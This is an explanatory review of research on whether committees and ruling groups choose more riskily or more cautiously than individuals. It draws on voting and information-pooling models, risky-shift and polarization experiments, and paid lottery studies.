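# Do small ruling groups decide more cautiously or more extremely than individuals? Evidence from experiments, committees and history

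## The question, the terms and what simple models predict

Small groups take many of the largest decisions in states and organisations. Cabinets decide whether to go to war, boards decide on mergers, and central bank committees set interest rates. Political thinkers have long asked whether such groups restrain or amplify what their members would do alone, and since the 1960s psychologists, economists and historians have studied the question using experiments, voting records and archives.

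The case for committees is that individual errors cancel out. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz 1988) traced their popularity to a belief that deciding together avoids some of the worst errors a single person might make. Central banks have acted on that belief. By a count from 2000 cited in *Elements of Optimal Monetary Policy Committee Design* (Vandenbussche 2006), 29 of 34 central banks had handed monetary policy to a committee. The case against committees is that discussion makes individual errors worse. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein 1999) argued that deliberation tends to push a group and its members further the way they already leaned. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer 1996) reviewed studies comparing bias in groups and individuals and found no general pattern.

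The dispute mixes three claims. The first is that groups choose, on average, more risk or less than their members would. The second is that the decisions of many groups vary less than the decisions of many individuals. The third, which is the one people usually care about, is that groups decide better. None of these implies the others. A committee that always takes slightly more risk than its members wanted may still make decisions that vary less than any member's would, and a committee's decisions can be consistent but wrong.

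A choice shift is the difference between a group's decision and the average of its members' earlier private choices. It is a risky shift if the decision is riskier than that average and a cautious shift if it is more cautious. In group polarization, the members' own preferences move after discussion, going further in the direction they already leaned on average. A choice shift can happen without polarization, as the arithmetic of voting will show.

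### Compared with whom, and who has the last word

A committee can decide better than its average member but worse than its best one. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) cites evidence that groups often do worse than their best member, or even than their median member. The best member is a hard standard, though, since people may not know beforehand who that is. For anyone designing a constitution, the relevant comparison is with the person who would otherwise rule alone, and that person is not a random draw from the committee. People who seek and gain sole power may well be bolder than the average minister, and no experiment on student volunteers measures that difference.

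Who holds final authority also matters. The members of a ruling committee hold it jointly, while an advisory group counsels one person who holds it alone. Central banks include both kinds of group. Vandenbussche records that at the end of 2003 the law in Canada, Israel and New Zealand left the interest rate to the governor, who in practice consulted a group of advisers. Most of the famous disastrous group decisions involved advisory groups. Before the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, for example, President Kennedy could have overruled all his advisers.

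Advice restrains a ruler less than a vote does. In experiments by the psychologist Yaniv, which Vandenbussche reviews, people estimated the dates of historical events and then saw an anonymous adviser's estimate. They gave the adviser's estimate less weight than their own, and the further apart the two were, the less weight they gave it. Taking advice made them more accurate, but not as much as it could have. So a ruler with advisers probably gets some of the benefit of a committee, but gets the least from the adviser who disagrees most.

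### Averaging

Suppose that n people each judge how much to stake on some venture, and that the group adopts the mean. Let s be the standard deviation of one person's judgment. Let r be the correlation between any two members' judgments, which is 0 if one member's view gives no clue to another's and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the mean is then

s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as the group grows. With five members, the standard deviation falls to 0.45s if r = 0, but only to 0.82s if r = 0.6. Adding more people of the same sort hardly helps, because at r = 0.6 even an endlessly large committee never gets below 0.77s, whereas two independent people reach 0.71s. Members do little to restrain each other if they were picked for likeness or all read the same briefing.

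This arithmetic supports the claim about spread but not the other two. The mean of five judgments has the same expected value as one judgment, so averaging alone produces no choice shift. If all five members overrate the venture by the same amount, the group overrates it by that amount too.

### Majorities

Committees often have to decide yes or no, and voting works differently from averaging. If 60% of a population favours a gamble and five people drawn at random vote on it without discussion, the chance that at least three favour it is about 68%. If only 40% of the population favours it, the chance is about 32%. Majority voting therefore produces a choice shift of about eight percentage points, towards risk in the first case and towards caution in the second, even though nobody has changed their mind.

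Finding that groups gamble more often than individuals does not show that members persuaded one another, because the voting rule alone can produce the difference. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* reports an experiment designed to separate the effect of the voting rule from that of persuasion. The experimenters recorded each person's choices in advance, combined them by the voting rule into simulated group decisions, and compared these with what the real groups decided. Any difference came from communication. They found some difference, because a minority occasionally persuaded a majority.

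Majority voting can enlarge a bias or nearly erase it. If an irrelevant fact, such as a defendant's manner, raises the share of individuals who vote to convict from 45% to 55%, the chance that most of a five-person group votes to convict rises from 41% to 59%, nearly twice the effect. If the same fact raises the individual share from 90% to 95%, the group's chance rises by less than one point. Kerr and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to conclude that there is no simple answer to whether groups or individuals are more biased. It depends on group size, where individuals start and, above all, how the group turns opinions into a decision. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) applies this to trials and concludes that an older finding, that juries are less biased than jurors, should hold only in relatively extreme cases.

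If "favours the gamble" is replaced with "is right", the same calculation gives the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, and votes independently, a majority is right more often than one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time with five voters and 73% with nine. If the probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

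This result depends heavily on the voters being independent. Theorists often model dependence by adding an opinion leader who sways the other votes, and Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to translate such a leader's influence into an ordinary correlation. Take the five voters again and suppose that on six occasions in ten they all copy one leader, who is no wiser than they are. The majority is then right about 63% of the time, so the group loses most of its advantage over one person deciding alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes in its review of the later theorems that two committees with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in accuracy, and that members whose errors run in opposite directions can do better than independent ones.

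### How many must agree

A simple majority is only one rule. Sah and Stiglitz study a committee of n people that accepts a project only if at least k of them approve. Each member approves a good project with one probability and a bad project with a lower one. Suppose these are 70% and 30%. The binomial formula then gives, for five members who judge independently:

| Decision rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
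|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 70% | 30% |
| Any one of five approves | 99.8% | 83% |
| Three of five approve | 84% | 16% |
| Four of five approve | 53% | 3% |
| All five approve | 17% | 0.2% |

Each extra approval required blocks more bad projects but also more good ones. A simple majority rejects more bad projects and accepts more good ones than a lone decider does, while unanimity rejects nearly everything. The best rule depends on the stakes and on the kind of mistake members tend to make. Sah and Stiglitz prove that simple majority is optimal when members are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and when a project picked at random would be worth nothing on average. If most proposals are ruinous and members accept bad ones more often than they reject good ones, a stricter rule is better.

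Committees with demanding approval rules are slow to leave the status quo, which is different from being cautious. Requiring five approvals to launch an attack prevents attacks, but the same requirement for ending a war prolongs it.

The result can also reverse when the committee only advises. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, looks at universities, where faculty committees recommend and administrators decide. Adding a second committee reduces promotions if administrators promote only candidates whom both committees support, but increases them if administrators are likely enough to promote when the committees disagree. If a ruler has two equally reliable advisers and follows them whenever they agree, he is more likely to act than with one adviser if his chance of going ahead when they disagree is above one-half. A ruler who is keen on a plan and needs only one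 adviser's support becomes more likely to act with each adviser added.

### When pooling evidence leads to extremes

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, members exchange only a yes or a no. In *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, Sobel (2006) instead assumes that members want the same thing, each holds some private evidence, and the group combines all of it perfectly. Such a group often should not settle in the middle of what its members would have recommended individually.

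Suppose five people are deciding how to divide money between a safe asset and a risky one. Each has weak, independent evidence that the risky asset will do better, enough to move them from 50% to 60% confidence. At 60%, a prudent person puts a little into the risky asset. When the five share their evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds of three to two together, giving about 7.6 to one, or 88%. At 88%, the prudent choice is to put in a lot, more than any of the five had proposed. If each had been 40% confident instead, the pooled figure would have been 12%, and the group would have been more cautious than any member. Sound reasoning can therefore produce both risky and cautious shifts.

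In other problems, the group's decision should stay within the range of its members' views. If five people estimate the number of balls in an urn and their errors are symmetrical, a group guess outside the range of all five would be odd. But in *On the relationship between individual and group decisions*, Sobel (2014) needs strong assumptions to guarantee even that. The paper proves that, with no restriction on what members might privately know, essentially any combination of individual recommendations and group decision is consistent with rationality. This also applies to advisory groups, since a single ruler who hears five informed advisers may rightly act more boldly than any of them urged. So a group that goes further than its members has not necessarily made an error.

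Glaeser and Sunstein use a numerical example to show that groups can be both more extreme and more accurate than individuals. Three people estimate an unknown quantity whose average value is zero, and receive noisy readings of 0, 1 and 2. Because they know how noisy the readings are, they keep their individual estimates close to zero, and the highest is 0.4. Once they share their readings, all three should settle on about 0.43. Under the same assumptions, moving from one person to three more than doubles the variance of the estimates but reduces the variance of their errors by more than a quarter.

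All of this requires that the evidence be independent and that members know how independent it is. Glaeser and Sunstein doubt the second condition. They argue that people tend to treat the opinions they hear as new information even when everyone got them from the same source. Applying their formulas to the example gives one person alone an error variance of 0.20. Five people who correctly pool independent readings reduce it to 0.11. If 60% of the noise is common to all five and they allow for that, the variance is 0.18, only slightly better than one person's. If they don't allow for it, the variance is 0.26, and the group is both less accurate and more confident than one person alone.

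Sobel acknowledges that perfect pooling is unrealistic, and notes that investment clubs took more risk than individual investors, which the model allows, but earned lower returns, which it does not. The argument is useful because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls a group's boldness foolish, who has to show what the members knew and whether each knew it independently of the others.

### When nobody wants to know

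People can pool evidence only if they are willing to look at it. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) asks how individually rational people could deny bad news together. The title comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used the word for a striving for agreement that overrides realistic appraisal.

In the model, several people share a project and all see the same news about it. No one has private information, so no one can be following a colleague who seems to know more. Each member cares about the final payoff and about how hopeful they feel in the meantime. When the news is bad, a member can accept it and stop investing, or explain it away and carry on, which keeps them hopeful for now but wastes effort.

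What the others do changes that bargain. Suppose first that carrying on still does some good even after bad news, as extra effort might in a struggling sports team. Colleagues who stay optimistic then make the true outlook less grim, and it becomes easier to face. But suppose that carrying on deepens the loss. The more my colleagues persist, the worse the truth is for me and the stronger my wish to look away. Denial spreads. Bénabou names this "Mutually Assured Delusion" and derives when a group could settle equally well into shared realism or shared denial:

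(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L).

Here q is the probability of good news, H and L are the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − a is the weight of other members' actions in each member's payoff. If good news has an 80% chance, H = 1 and L = −2, the condition holds once 1 − a exceeds 30%. Then, if members care moderately about present comfort, the group can settle into either facing the facts or denying them. With some values of these quantities, a person who would always face the facts when working alone would always join in denying them in a group.

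In Bénabou's model, subordinates also adopt their leader's realism or denial about bad news when the leader's decisions affect everyone and theirs barely affect the leader. Where persisting does harm, members would be better off if they had protected dissent in advance, even though they may all prefer not to hear the bad news once it arrives. Bénabou cites experiments in which people adjusted too little to bad news about their own intelligence or looks, along with official reports on corporate and space-shuttle disasters, but acknowledges that no formal study had yet tested such motivated belief across a whole firm or market. The model proves that collective denial is possible among sensible people, but observation is needed to establish how common it is.

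### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the cleanest way to detect a choice shift, because the experimenter can record private choices first, assign people to groups at random and subtract the effect of the voting rule. Experimenters can also test competing explanations for why members shift, such as persuasive arguments or comparison with others, and can measure the quality of decisions when a task has a right answer. But strangers grouped at random are likely to have less correlated views than colleagues whom a leader has picked. The averaging formula therefore implies that experiments may overstate how much members of a real ruling group restrain one another.

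Committees that set interest rates or make forecasts face real consequences, and researchers can score their decisions against later events. This provides good evidence on whether groups decide better, within the range of fairly moderate choices such committees make. But researchers usually lack a comparison with individuals, because they cannot rerun the same decade with a lone governor, and records seldom include the private opinions members formed before the meeting.

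Case histories are the only source on decisions about war and mass killing. Minutes, tapes and memoirs can show whether a warning reached the group and what happened to the person who brought it. We need to know both to distinguish Bénabou's denial from Sobel's honest pooling. But historians mostly pick cases because they ended badly, and each case has only one outcome, which could be the result of bad luck as well as bad procedure. Many cases also concern advisory groups, and these cases apply to ruling committees only by analogy.

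## Experiments on group discussion and hypothetical risks

Before 1961, most people who wrote about committees expected them to be timid or middling. The business writer William Whyte complained in 1956 that they suppressed boldness, and in 1960 the psychologists Cartwright and Zander concluded that a group's decision was probably close to the average of its members' views. Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, contradicted both expectations, as St. Jean (1970) recounts in *Information and Interaction in Group Risk Taking*. Stoner had male graduate students in industrial management make a series of imaginary decisions alone and then in groups that had to agree. The groups chose significantly more risk than their members had chosen on average.

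### The questionnaire

Stoner used the Choice Dilemmas Task, a questionnaire that the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had devised in 1959 to measure how much risk individuals will take. In each of its 12 short stories, someone must choose between two courses of action, one more attractive but less likely to succeed.

In one story, which St. Jean reproduces, Mr. G is a competent chess player with a low ranking who meets the favourite early in a national tournament. He notices a deceptive but risky manoeuvre. He may win quickly if it works, but will almost certainly lose if it fails. The respondent imagines advising Mr. G and marks the lowest chance of success at which he should try it: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 10 in 10. A lower answer means the respondent would accept more risk.

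If five people mark 3, 5, 5, 7 and 9, an average of 5.8, and then agree as a group on 5, the group has made a risky shift of 0.8. Researchers usually add up the answers to all the stories and compare the group's total with the average of its members' earlier totals.

Stoner's students were future managers, who may have wanted to look bold in front of one another. To rule this out, Bem, Kogan and Wallach (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, repeated the experiment with liberal-arts undergraduates who did not know each other, in all-male and all-female groups. Both sexes shifted towards risk. When members answered again in private after the discussion, their answers had shifted as far towards risk as the group decisions, and this shift remained two to six weeks later. People who did not discuss the stories showed no shift over time. So these students had changed their own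 preferences as well as going along with the group.

### From risky shifts to polarization

Some stories reliably make groups more cautious. *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift* (Myers, Wong and Murdoch, 1971) used three stories on which earlier groups had shifted towards risk and three on which they had shifted towards caution. Before discussion, students wanted odds of success of about 3.4 in 10 on the first three and about 7 in 10 on the others. Discussion moved them further in the direction they already leaned.

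Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had already extended this pattern beyond risk in 1969, in *The group as a polarizer of attitudes*. French students who began with a favourable view of President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him, and their unfavourable view of Americans worsened. According to an overview by EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni held that groups are likely to polarize when the topic engages their members personally. By contrast, people matching the lengths of lines, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, have little reason to care about the answer.

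The risky shift thus became one case of group polarization. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers have since found polarization in hundreds of experiments. Mock jurors, for example, became more lenient after discussing weak evidence and harsher after discussing strong evidence. The basic requirement is that all members start on the same side of the neutral point.

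In the best-known political example, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Small groups from the same city discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike. This setup is closer to a politically selected committee than the chess story is, because the researchers screened people for their views. But the study measured opinions that nobody had to act on.

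### Why members move

Wallach, Kogan and Bem at first suspected diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less to blame for a failed decision when several people share it. They tested this in *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (1963) by paying students for correct answers to old college-entrance questions and letting them choose the difficulty. The easiest questions, which one student in ten had failed, paid 17 cents. The hardest, which nine in ten had failed, paid $1.50, so every level was worth about 15 cents on average. Male students who had to discuss the choice and agree on a level took more risk than those who chose alone.

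That result fits diffusion of responsibility, but other results do not. In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, 360 undergraduates in groups of five either discussed and agreed, discussed without having to agree, or agreed without discussing. Discussion shifted answers substantially towards risk, whether or not the group had to agree. Groups that agreed without discussing also shared responsibility, yet they averaged their members' answers. Diffusion of responsibility also does not easily explain why people remain bolder when they answer alone afterwards, or why some stories make groups more cautious.

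Bem and colleagues also considered leadership as an explanation for the shift towards risk, because members who took more risk at the start seemed more influential to the others. But people may see someone as influential because the group ended up agreeing with them. And if bold people were generally more persuasive, groups should not shift towards caution on the cautious stories.

Two other explanations have lasted better. According to social comparison theory, people want to be at least as bold as their peers where boldness is admired, and at least as careful where care is admired. When they learn that they are only average, they shift further in the admired direction. Students in the experiment by Myers and colleagues did overestimate how bold they were compared with their peers on the risky stories, guessing that fellow students would want odds about a point more cautious than their own.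 According to persuasive arguments theory, members who lean the same way do so for different reasons, so discussion gives each of them new reasons, mostly for the side they already favoured.

Experimenters can separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning what others chose by controlling what people learn. St. Jean gave students arguments for and against the risk, the odds that others had chosen, both, or neither. Some students took part in groups and others alone, with 15 in each of the eight conditions. Groups that heard arguments showed a full shift towards risk, while groups that learned only one another's odds barely shifted. Among students working alone, arguments had a small effect and other people's odds had none.

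Myers and colleagues ran a similar test with ten groups in each condition and included cautious stories. The table gives the average change per story on the ten-point scale.

| What the group did | Risky stories | Cautious stories |
|---|---|---|
| Told each other their answers, with no discussion | 0.16 towards risk | 0.16 towards caution |
| Discussed without revealing their answers | 0.59 towards risk | 0.37 towards caution |
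| Did both | 0.34 towards risk | 0.19 towards caution |

All three procedures caused significant polarization. Discussion without revealed answers had the largest effect, but the differences between conditions could have been chance. Members who only discussed could hardly infer each other's answers, since their guesses were off by 2.11 points on average, compared with 2.39 for guesses about people in other groups. Still, discussion alone corrected their belief that other students were less bold, so comparison may have contributed to polarization in their groups too.

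A different test used groups containing two opposed camps. Social comparison implies that each camp should become more extreme, widening the gap, while persuasive arguments theory implies that the gap should narrow because each side hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports "massive depolarization effects" in two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. These effects were much larger than the ordinary polarization that also appeared. The gap narrowed most on less popular topics, where members were more likely to hear something new.

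Researchers disagreed about whether arguments alone are enough to polarize a group. The psychologists Sanders and Baron held that people shift their positions because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* rejects this view. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments concluded that both processes operate and that arguments usually have the larger effect. His conclusion is reasonable, since groups polarize when members hear arguments without learning each other's positions, and polarize more weakly when they learn positions without hearing arguments.

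Judging whether a group has gone wrong requires knowing why its members shifted. Members who shift because they heard new and independent reasons may be pooling evidence sensibly, as in Sobel's model, but those who shift to keep up with their peers have learned nothing about the risk itself. Repetition can also shift people's views without adding evidence. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member spoke about an issue and how often each heard others speak about it. People became more extreme by repeating their own views, especially in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. A committee that discusses the same case every week could therefore grow more confident without learning anything new.

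Group identity is another possible explanation. Members may move towards the position they think sets their group apart from outsiders. Gabbay and colleagues class this among the less prominent explanations, but it would matter more than the others in a party or a revolutionary movement, where holding the right position is part of belonging.

### How the framing of a disagreement can move a group

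Arguments and comparison explain why the more moderate members move, but not where a group settles when its members lean the same way by different amounts. Gabbay and colleagues illustrate the problem with three investors who want to put $4 million, $5 million and $6 million into a new company. The investors argue about the company's chance of success, not the amount to invest, and they put that chance at 60%, 70% and 75%. The middle investor's amount is equally far from the other two, but her estimate of the chance of success is closer to the bolder investor's. Those two can therefore agree more easily, perhaps on $5.5 million, and the third gives way.

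The group ends up above its starting average even though nobody offered new evidence. If the investors had averaged their confidence instead, they would have been about 68% sure, which by their own standards would have justified roughly $4.8 million.

This should happen often, because the best stake rises faster and faster with confidence. For a small even-money bet with probability p of winning, the best stake is approximately

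w = (2p − 1) / [8αp(1 − p)],

where α measures how much the person dislikes risk. Going from 60% to 70% confidence raises the stake by about 0.13/α, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by about 0.64/α. At the bold end, people who want very different stakes may therefore hold almost the same view of the odds.

To test this, Gabbay and colleagues put American football fans into online groups of three who had all picked the same team. Each fan could bet up to $7 that would otherwise go to charity. Of 198 groups, 159 agreed on a single bet after 20 to 30 minutes. Those backing the favourite raised their average bet by $1.45, while those backing the underdog raised theirs by 19 cents, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

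The framing theory, unlike either of the standard theories, predicts this gap because the bets depended on the margin of victory, while fans find it easier to discuss who will win. Someone can sensibly bet on an underdog that they expect to lose narrowly. Some underdog backers therefore expected their team to win and others expected it to lose, and the bolder backers agreed with each other no more than the cautious ones did.

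Among groups backing the favourite, those that initially disagreed widely shifted by $1.84, and those that disagreed less shifted by $0.92. Groups in which everyone could talk to everyone shifted by $2.10, compared with $1.09 when messages had to pass through the member with the middle bet. A mathematical version of the theory reproduced the average final bets reasonably well, although it underestimated the shift in the fully connected groups. A rule that the group adopts its middle member's bet failed badly.

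Gabbay and colleagues give an example from military planning that shows why this could matter in government. Staff officers may agree that an objective is worth taking and argue only about how hard the enemy will defend it. The number of troops they choose then depends on which officers find it easy to agree about the enemy. Whoever chooses the question for discussion can influence the decision without arguing for any particular number.

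### How far the results carry

The usual criticism of this research is that participants lose nothing when the hypothetical Mr. G loses his game. Michael (1968), in *Risk Taking in Individual and Group Decision Making*, argued that the risky shift might be a by-product of how researchers administered the questionnaire. Michael accepted that experiments with real payoffs were sounder, but objected that they resembled simple gambling and that almost nobody had studied permanent groups making complex decisions.

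The shift persists when the consequences are real. Besides the study of exam questions, St. Jean describes one in which students risked unpleasant side effects from smells and another in which they bet on a roulette wheel. Groups took more risk in both. Runyan (1971), in *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, had groups make decisions for an outside person and found no difference in risk between real and hypothetical cases. But these stakes are far smaller than a cabinet's, and Michael's objection about complexity still applies.

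Most of the participants were students who had just met, but the shift also occurs in other groups. St. Jean cites a study by Siegel and Zajonc in which teams of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a social worker shifted towards risk as much on dilemmas from their own field as on the standard stories. In a master's thesis, Runyan found that friends took more risk than strangers, and that groups whose decision was only advisory took more than groups whose decision was binding. If that holds at the top of a state, a circle of old comrades could be bolder than experiments with strangers suggest, and an advisory group bolder than a ruling committee. But this is only one thesis, and its advisory groups did not face a ruler whose favour they needed.

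The response scale is a more technical reason to doubt the risky shift. In the example of the five people who agreed on 5, the group adopted its middle member's answer, which counted as a risky shift because one cautious member had pulled up the average. Belovicz and Finch replaced the fixed choices with a continuous scale and used different statistics in *A Critical Analysis of the "Risky Shift" Phenomenon* (1971), and they no longer found a significant shift. This weakens the evidence for a general move towards risk, but it does not refute polarization. Groups that agreed without discussion averaged their answers, so the need to agree did not produce the shift by itself. Gabbay and colleagues gave their groups evenly or nearly evenly spaced bets, so that a majority on one side could not explain the result.

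The choice of items is a more serious problem. Since some stories move groups towards risk and others towards caution, a researcher can change the average result by changing the mix. Some tasks do not follow the polarization pattern. For *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969) paid 84 male students to predict which of two lights would come on. The rarer light paid more, so both choices were worth the same on average. When the rarer light came on four times in ten, students chose it 51.6% of the time when alone and 46.6% in groups of three. When it came on twice in ten, groups chose it more often than their members had alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Simple majority voting would have shifted the groups' choices in the opposite direction in both cases.

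The broadest survey is *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* (2016), which combines 126 effect sizes from 33 articles and finds an overall tendency towards risk. The shift depends on how much members see of one another's preferences, the culture where the study takes place, how much the decision affects the people making it, and whether the task favours risk or caution. The survey appeared as a conference abstract and gives no figure for the average size of the shift. Its overall result is a poor guide to how a cabinet will decide whether to go to war, because it reflects the mix of tasks that researchers happened to choose. The cabinet's problem may be more like the stories that make groups cautious than those that make them take risks.

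### Groups selected for a shared ideology

These findings predict that a committee whose members were chosen for their ideology will move in the direction of that ideology. A group that admires daring and thinks its enemies weak should become more willing to attack, while a group that abhors war should become less willing. A group that fears disorder may take few risks abroad but approve harsh measures at home. A ruler who fills a committee with like-minded people removes the opposed camps that narrowed disagreements in the experiments with 455 students.

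It is less clear how far such a group would move. Members who have read the same books and attended the same meetings for years may have few new arguments to offer each other, and in the football experiment, groups with less disagreement shifted less. A long-established committee might therefore start from an extreme position and move only a little at each meeting. Comparison and repetition push towards larger shifts, because members can still compete to seem the most committed and keep repeating the same case. The experiments cannot settle which effect is stronger, because most of them follow only a single discussion.

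The pattern of communication would matter too. In the football experiment, the shift was smaller when messages passed through the member with the middle view. Gabbay and colleagues' model gives more weight to the member who relays the messages. If that member is a leader with extreme views, the group should shift towards the extreme, although they did not test that case.

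## Paid experiments on risk, reasoning and strategy

The students who advised Mr. G on his chess game had nothing at stake. Psychologists in the 1960s sometimes paid their participants, and economists have done so routinely since the late 1990s. The economists' experiments use gambles, where the right choice depends partly on taste, and problems and games where some answers are clearly better than others.

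### Lotteries

A common task is a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak gave students a version in which the safer lottery pays $6.00 or $4.80 and the riskier one pays $11.50 or $0.30. In each choice, both lotteries have the same chance of paying the higher prize, and that chance rises from zero in the first choice to 90% in the last. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, would take the safer lottery five times and then switch. Most people switch later, and the number of safe choices they make measures their caution.

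Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), in *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments*, used a menu of this kind and found no significant difference in average caution between three-person groups and a separate set of individuals. But when the same people chose alone, then in groups, then alone again, the groups were significantly more cautious than their members had been on average.

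In *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, Shupp and Williams (2003) asked 52 individuals and 16 groups of three for the most they would pay for each of nine lotteries. Each lottery offered $20 per person, with chances of winning ranging from 10% to 90%. A 10% chance of $20 is worth $2 on average, so anyone who offers only $1.50 is being cautious. Groups offered less than individuals for the lotteries with the lowest chances of winning. When the chances were highest, groups offered about what the lottery was worth, while individuals offered somewhat less.

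*How groups reach agreement in risky choices* (Zhang and Casari, 2009) reports a similar pattern. In the experiment, 120 students chose 15 times between a sure 50 tokens and a chance of winning 150. When the gamble was poor value, individuals took it 2% of the time and groups 0.4%. When it was good value, individuals took it 57.4% of the time and groups 61.7%. Groups had to agree unanimously or risk earning nothing. In 159 disagreements, a lone dissenter prevailed 30 times, most often when the dissenter wanted the risk-neutral option.

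In a different task, where people decide how much money to put into a risky investment, groups usually invest more than individuals. In *Risk Taking and Information Aggregation in Groups*, Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015) review earlier work and suggest that groups come closer to risk neutrality, which may explain both these investment results and some of the lottery results. On this view, a group is bolder than its members about good bets and more careful about bad ones. But this does not fit every experiment. In the one by Ambrus and colleagues, the students were already more cautious than a risk-neutral person, and their groups were slightly more cautious still.

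Some of what looks like a group effect may come from deciding for other people. In an investment experiment by the economist Matthias Sutter, individuals who chose alone on behalf of a group invested more than those who chose for themselves, and about as much as real groups did. Charness and Sutter (see *Suggested further reading*) compare this with a coordination game in which responsibility for a partner changed the behaviour of about a third of players, nearly 90% of whom moved to the safer strategy. Responsibility can therefore make people take more risk or less. A dictator also risks other people's lives and money, which an experiment that compares a group with people betting for themselves doesn't capture.

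### Who is in the group

*Can gender diversity prevent risky choice shifts?* (Lima de Miranda, Detlefsen and Schmidt, 2025) reports an experiment with 492 people from a student canteen in Kiel, Germany. The researchers formed 164 groups of three strangers, ranging from all-female to all-male, without telling anyone that gender mattered. Each person and each group chose one of six coin-toss lotteries, numbered 1 to 6. Lottery 1 paid a sure €4 per member, and lottery 6 paid either €9 or €1.

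Overall, the groups took no more risk than their members. But groups with a male majority chose lotteries 0.29 of a step riskier than their members' average, while groups with a female majority showed no significant shift. When the groups were compared with their middle member instead of the average, the shift in male-majority groups was no longer statistically significant by itself, but it was still larger than in female-majority groups. Bougheas and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment by Nieboer, in which all-male groups took more risk than men alone and all-female groups took no more than women alone. The effect is small, but it is relevant to ruling groups because most of them have historically been male.

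In the Kiel groups with a male majority, the members whom others named as driving the decision described themselves as more willing to take risks than the rest. Lima de Miranda and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ertac and Gurdal in which men who wanted to decide for their group took more risk on its behalf than men who did not. These findings slightly support the idea that people who seek sole power are bolder than their colleagues. If so, a committee could show a risky shift and still choose less risk than a sole ruler would.

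### The pull of the middle

Ambrus and colleagues studied how a group's choice depends on its members' individual choices. Each member of a five-person group first secretly recorded what the group should choose. The group then talked face to face in a private room, with no set voting rule. There was an even chance that one of the private choices would count instead of the group's, which gave members a reason to record their choices honestly. Across 78 group decisions, individuals made 6.31 safe choices on average and groups made 6.41.

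This small cautious shift was statistically significant, but the groups' choices did not differ significantly from their middle members' choices, which averaged 6.44. A few bold people lowered the individual average without making the groups bolder, just as one cautious member can create an apparent risky shift on the Choice Dilemmas questionnaire.

The researchers tested whether being in a group had an effect of its own by fitting an equation that predicted the group's choice from its members' five choices, ranked by caution. A general pull towards risk or safety would have appeared as an extra constant in the equation, but they found no significant one. The middle member and the next bolder one had a strong influence. The most cautious member had some influence, perhaps because arguments for safety are easy to make, and the boldest had almost none.

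By the time members joined new groups, their private choices had also moved about 40% of the way towards their previous group's decision, and those who had held extreme views moved most. This is the opposite of group polarization, probably because these groups mixed bold and cautious people.

The experiments gave mixed results on whether group decisions vary less than individual ones. Shupp and Williams found that group decisions varied significantly less in seven of their nine lotteries. The table compares the two studies that give full figures.

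| | Ambrus and colleagues: safe choices out of ten | Lima de Miranda and colleagues: lottery chosen, 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual choice | 6.31 | 3.48 |
| Average group choice | 6.41 | 3.58 |
| Standard deviation of individual choices | 1.30 | 1.79 |
| Standard deviation of group choices | 0.86 | 1.73 |

Groups in the Kiel study varied almost as much as individuals, whereas groups in the first study varied about a third less. If each Kiel group had adopted its members' average, the standard deviation would have been 1.22, so discussion removed most of the reduction in variation that averaging would have produced. The researchers had deliberately formed many single-sex groups, which increased the differences between groups, but all-male groups still had a standard deviation of 1.52, compared with 1.74 for individual men. Three strangers who talk for up to five minutes may follow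 whoever speaks first, in which case group decisions would vary almost as much as individual ones.

### Problems with a right answer

Psychologists separate matters of judgment, such as how much risk to take, from tasks where a member who finds the answer can show the others that it is right. In the second kind a group needs only one person who sees the solution. If each member would solve the problem alone with probability p, a group of r people should solve it with probability

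P = 1 − (1 − p)^r.

If each person has a 40% chance of solving a problem alone, a pair should succeed 64% of the time and a group of five 92%. This standard, known as "truth wins", tests whether a group does as well as its best member. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (Cooper and Kagel, 2004) recounts how it weakened earlier evidence in favour of groups. In the 1930s Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved more word puzzles than individuals did. After Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon proposed the stricter standard in 1955, researchers reanalysed her data and others' and found that groups usually fell short of it.

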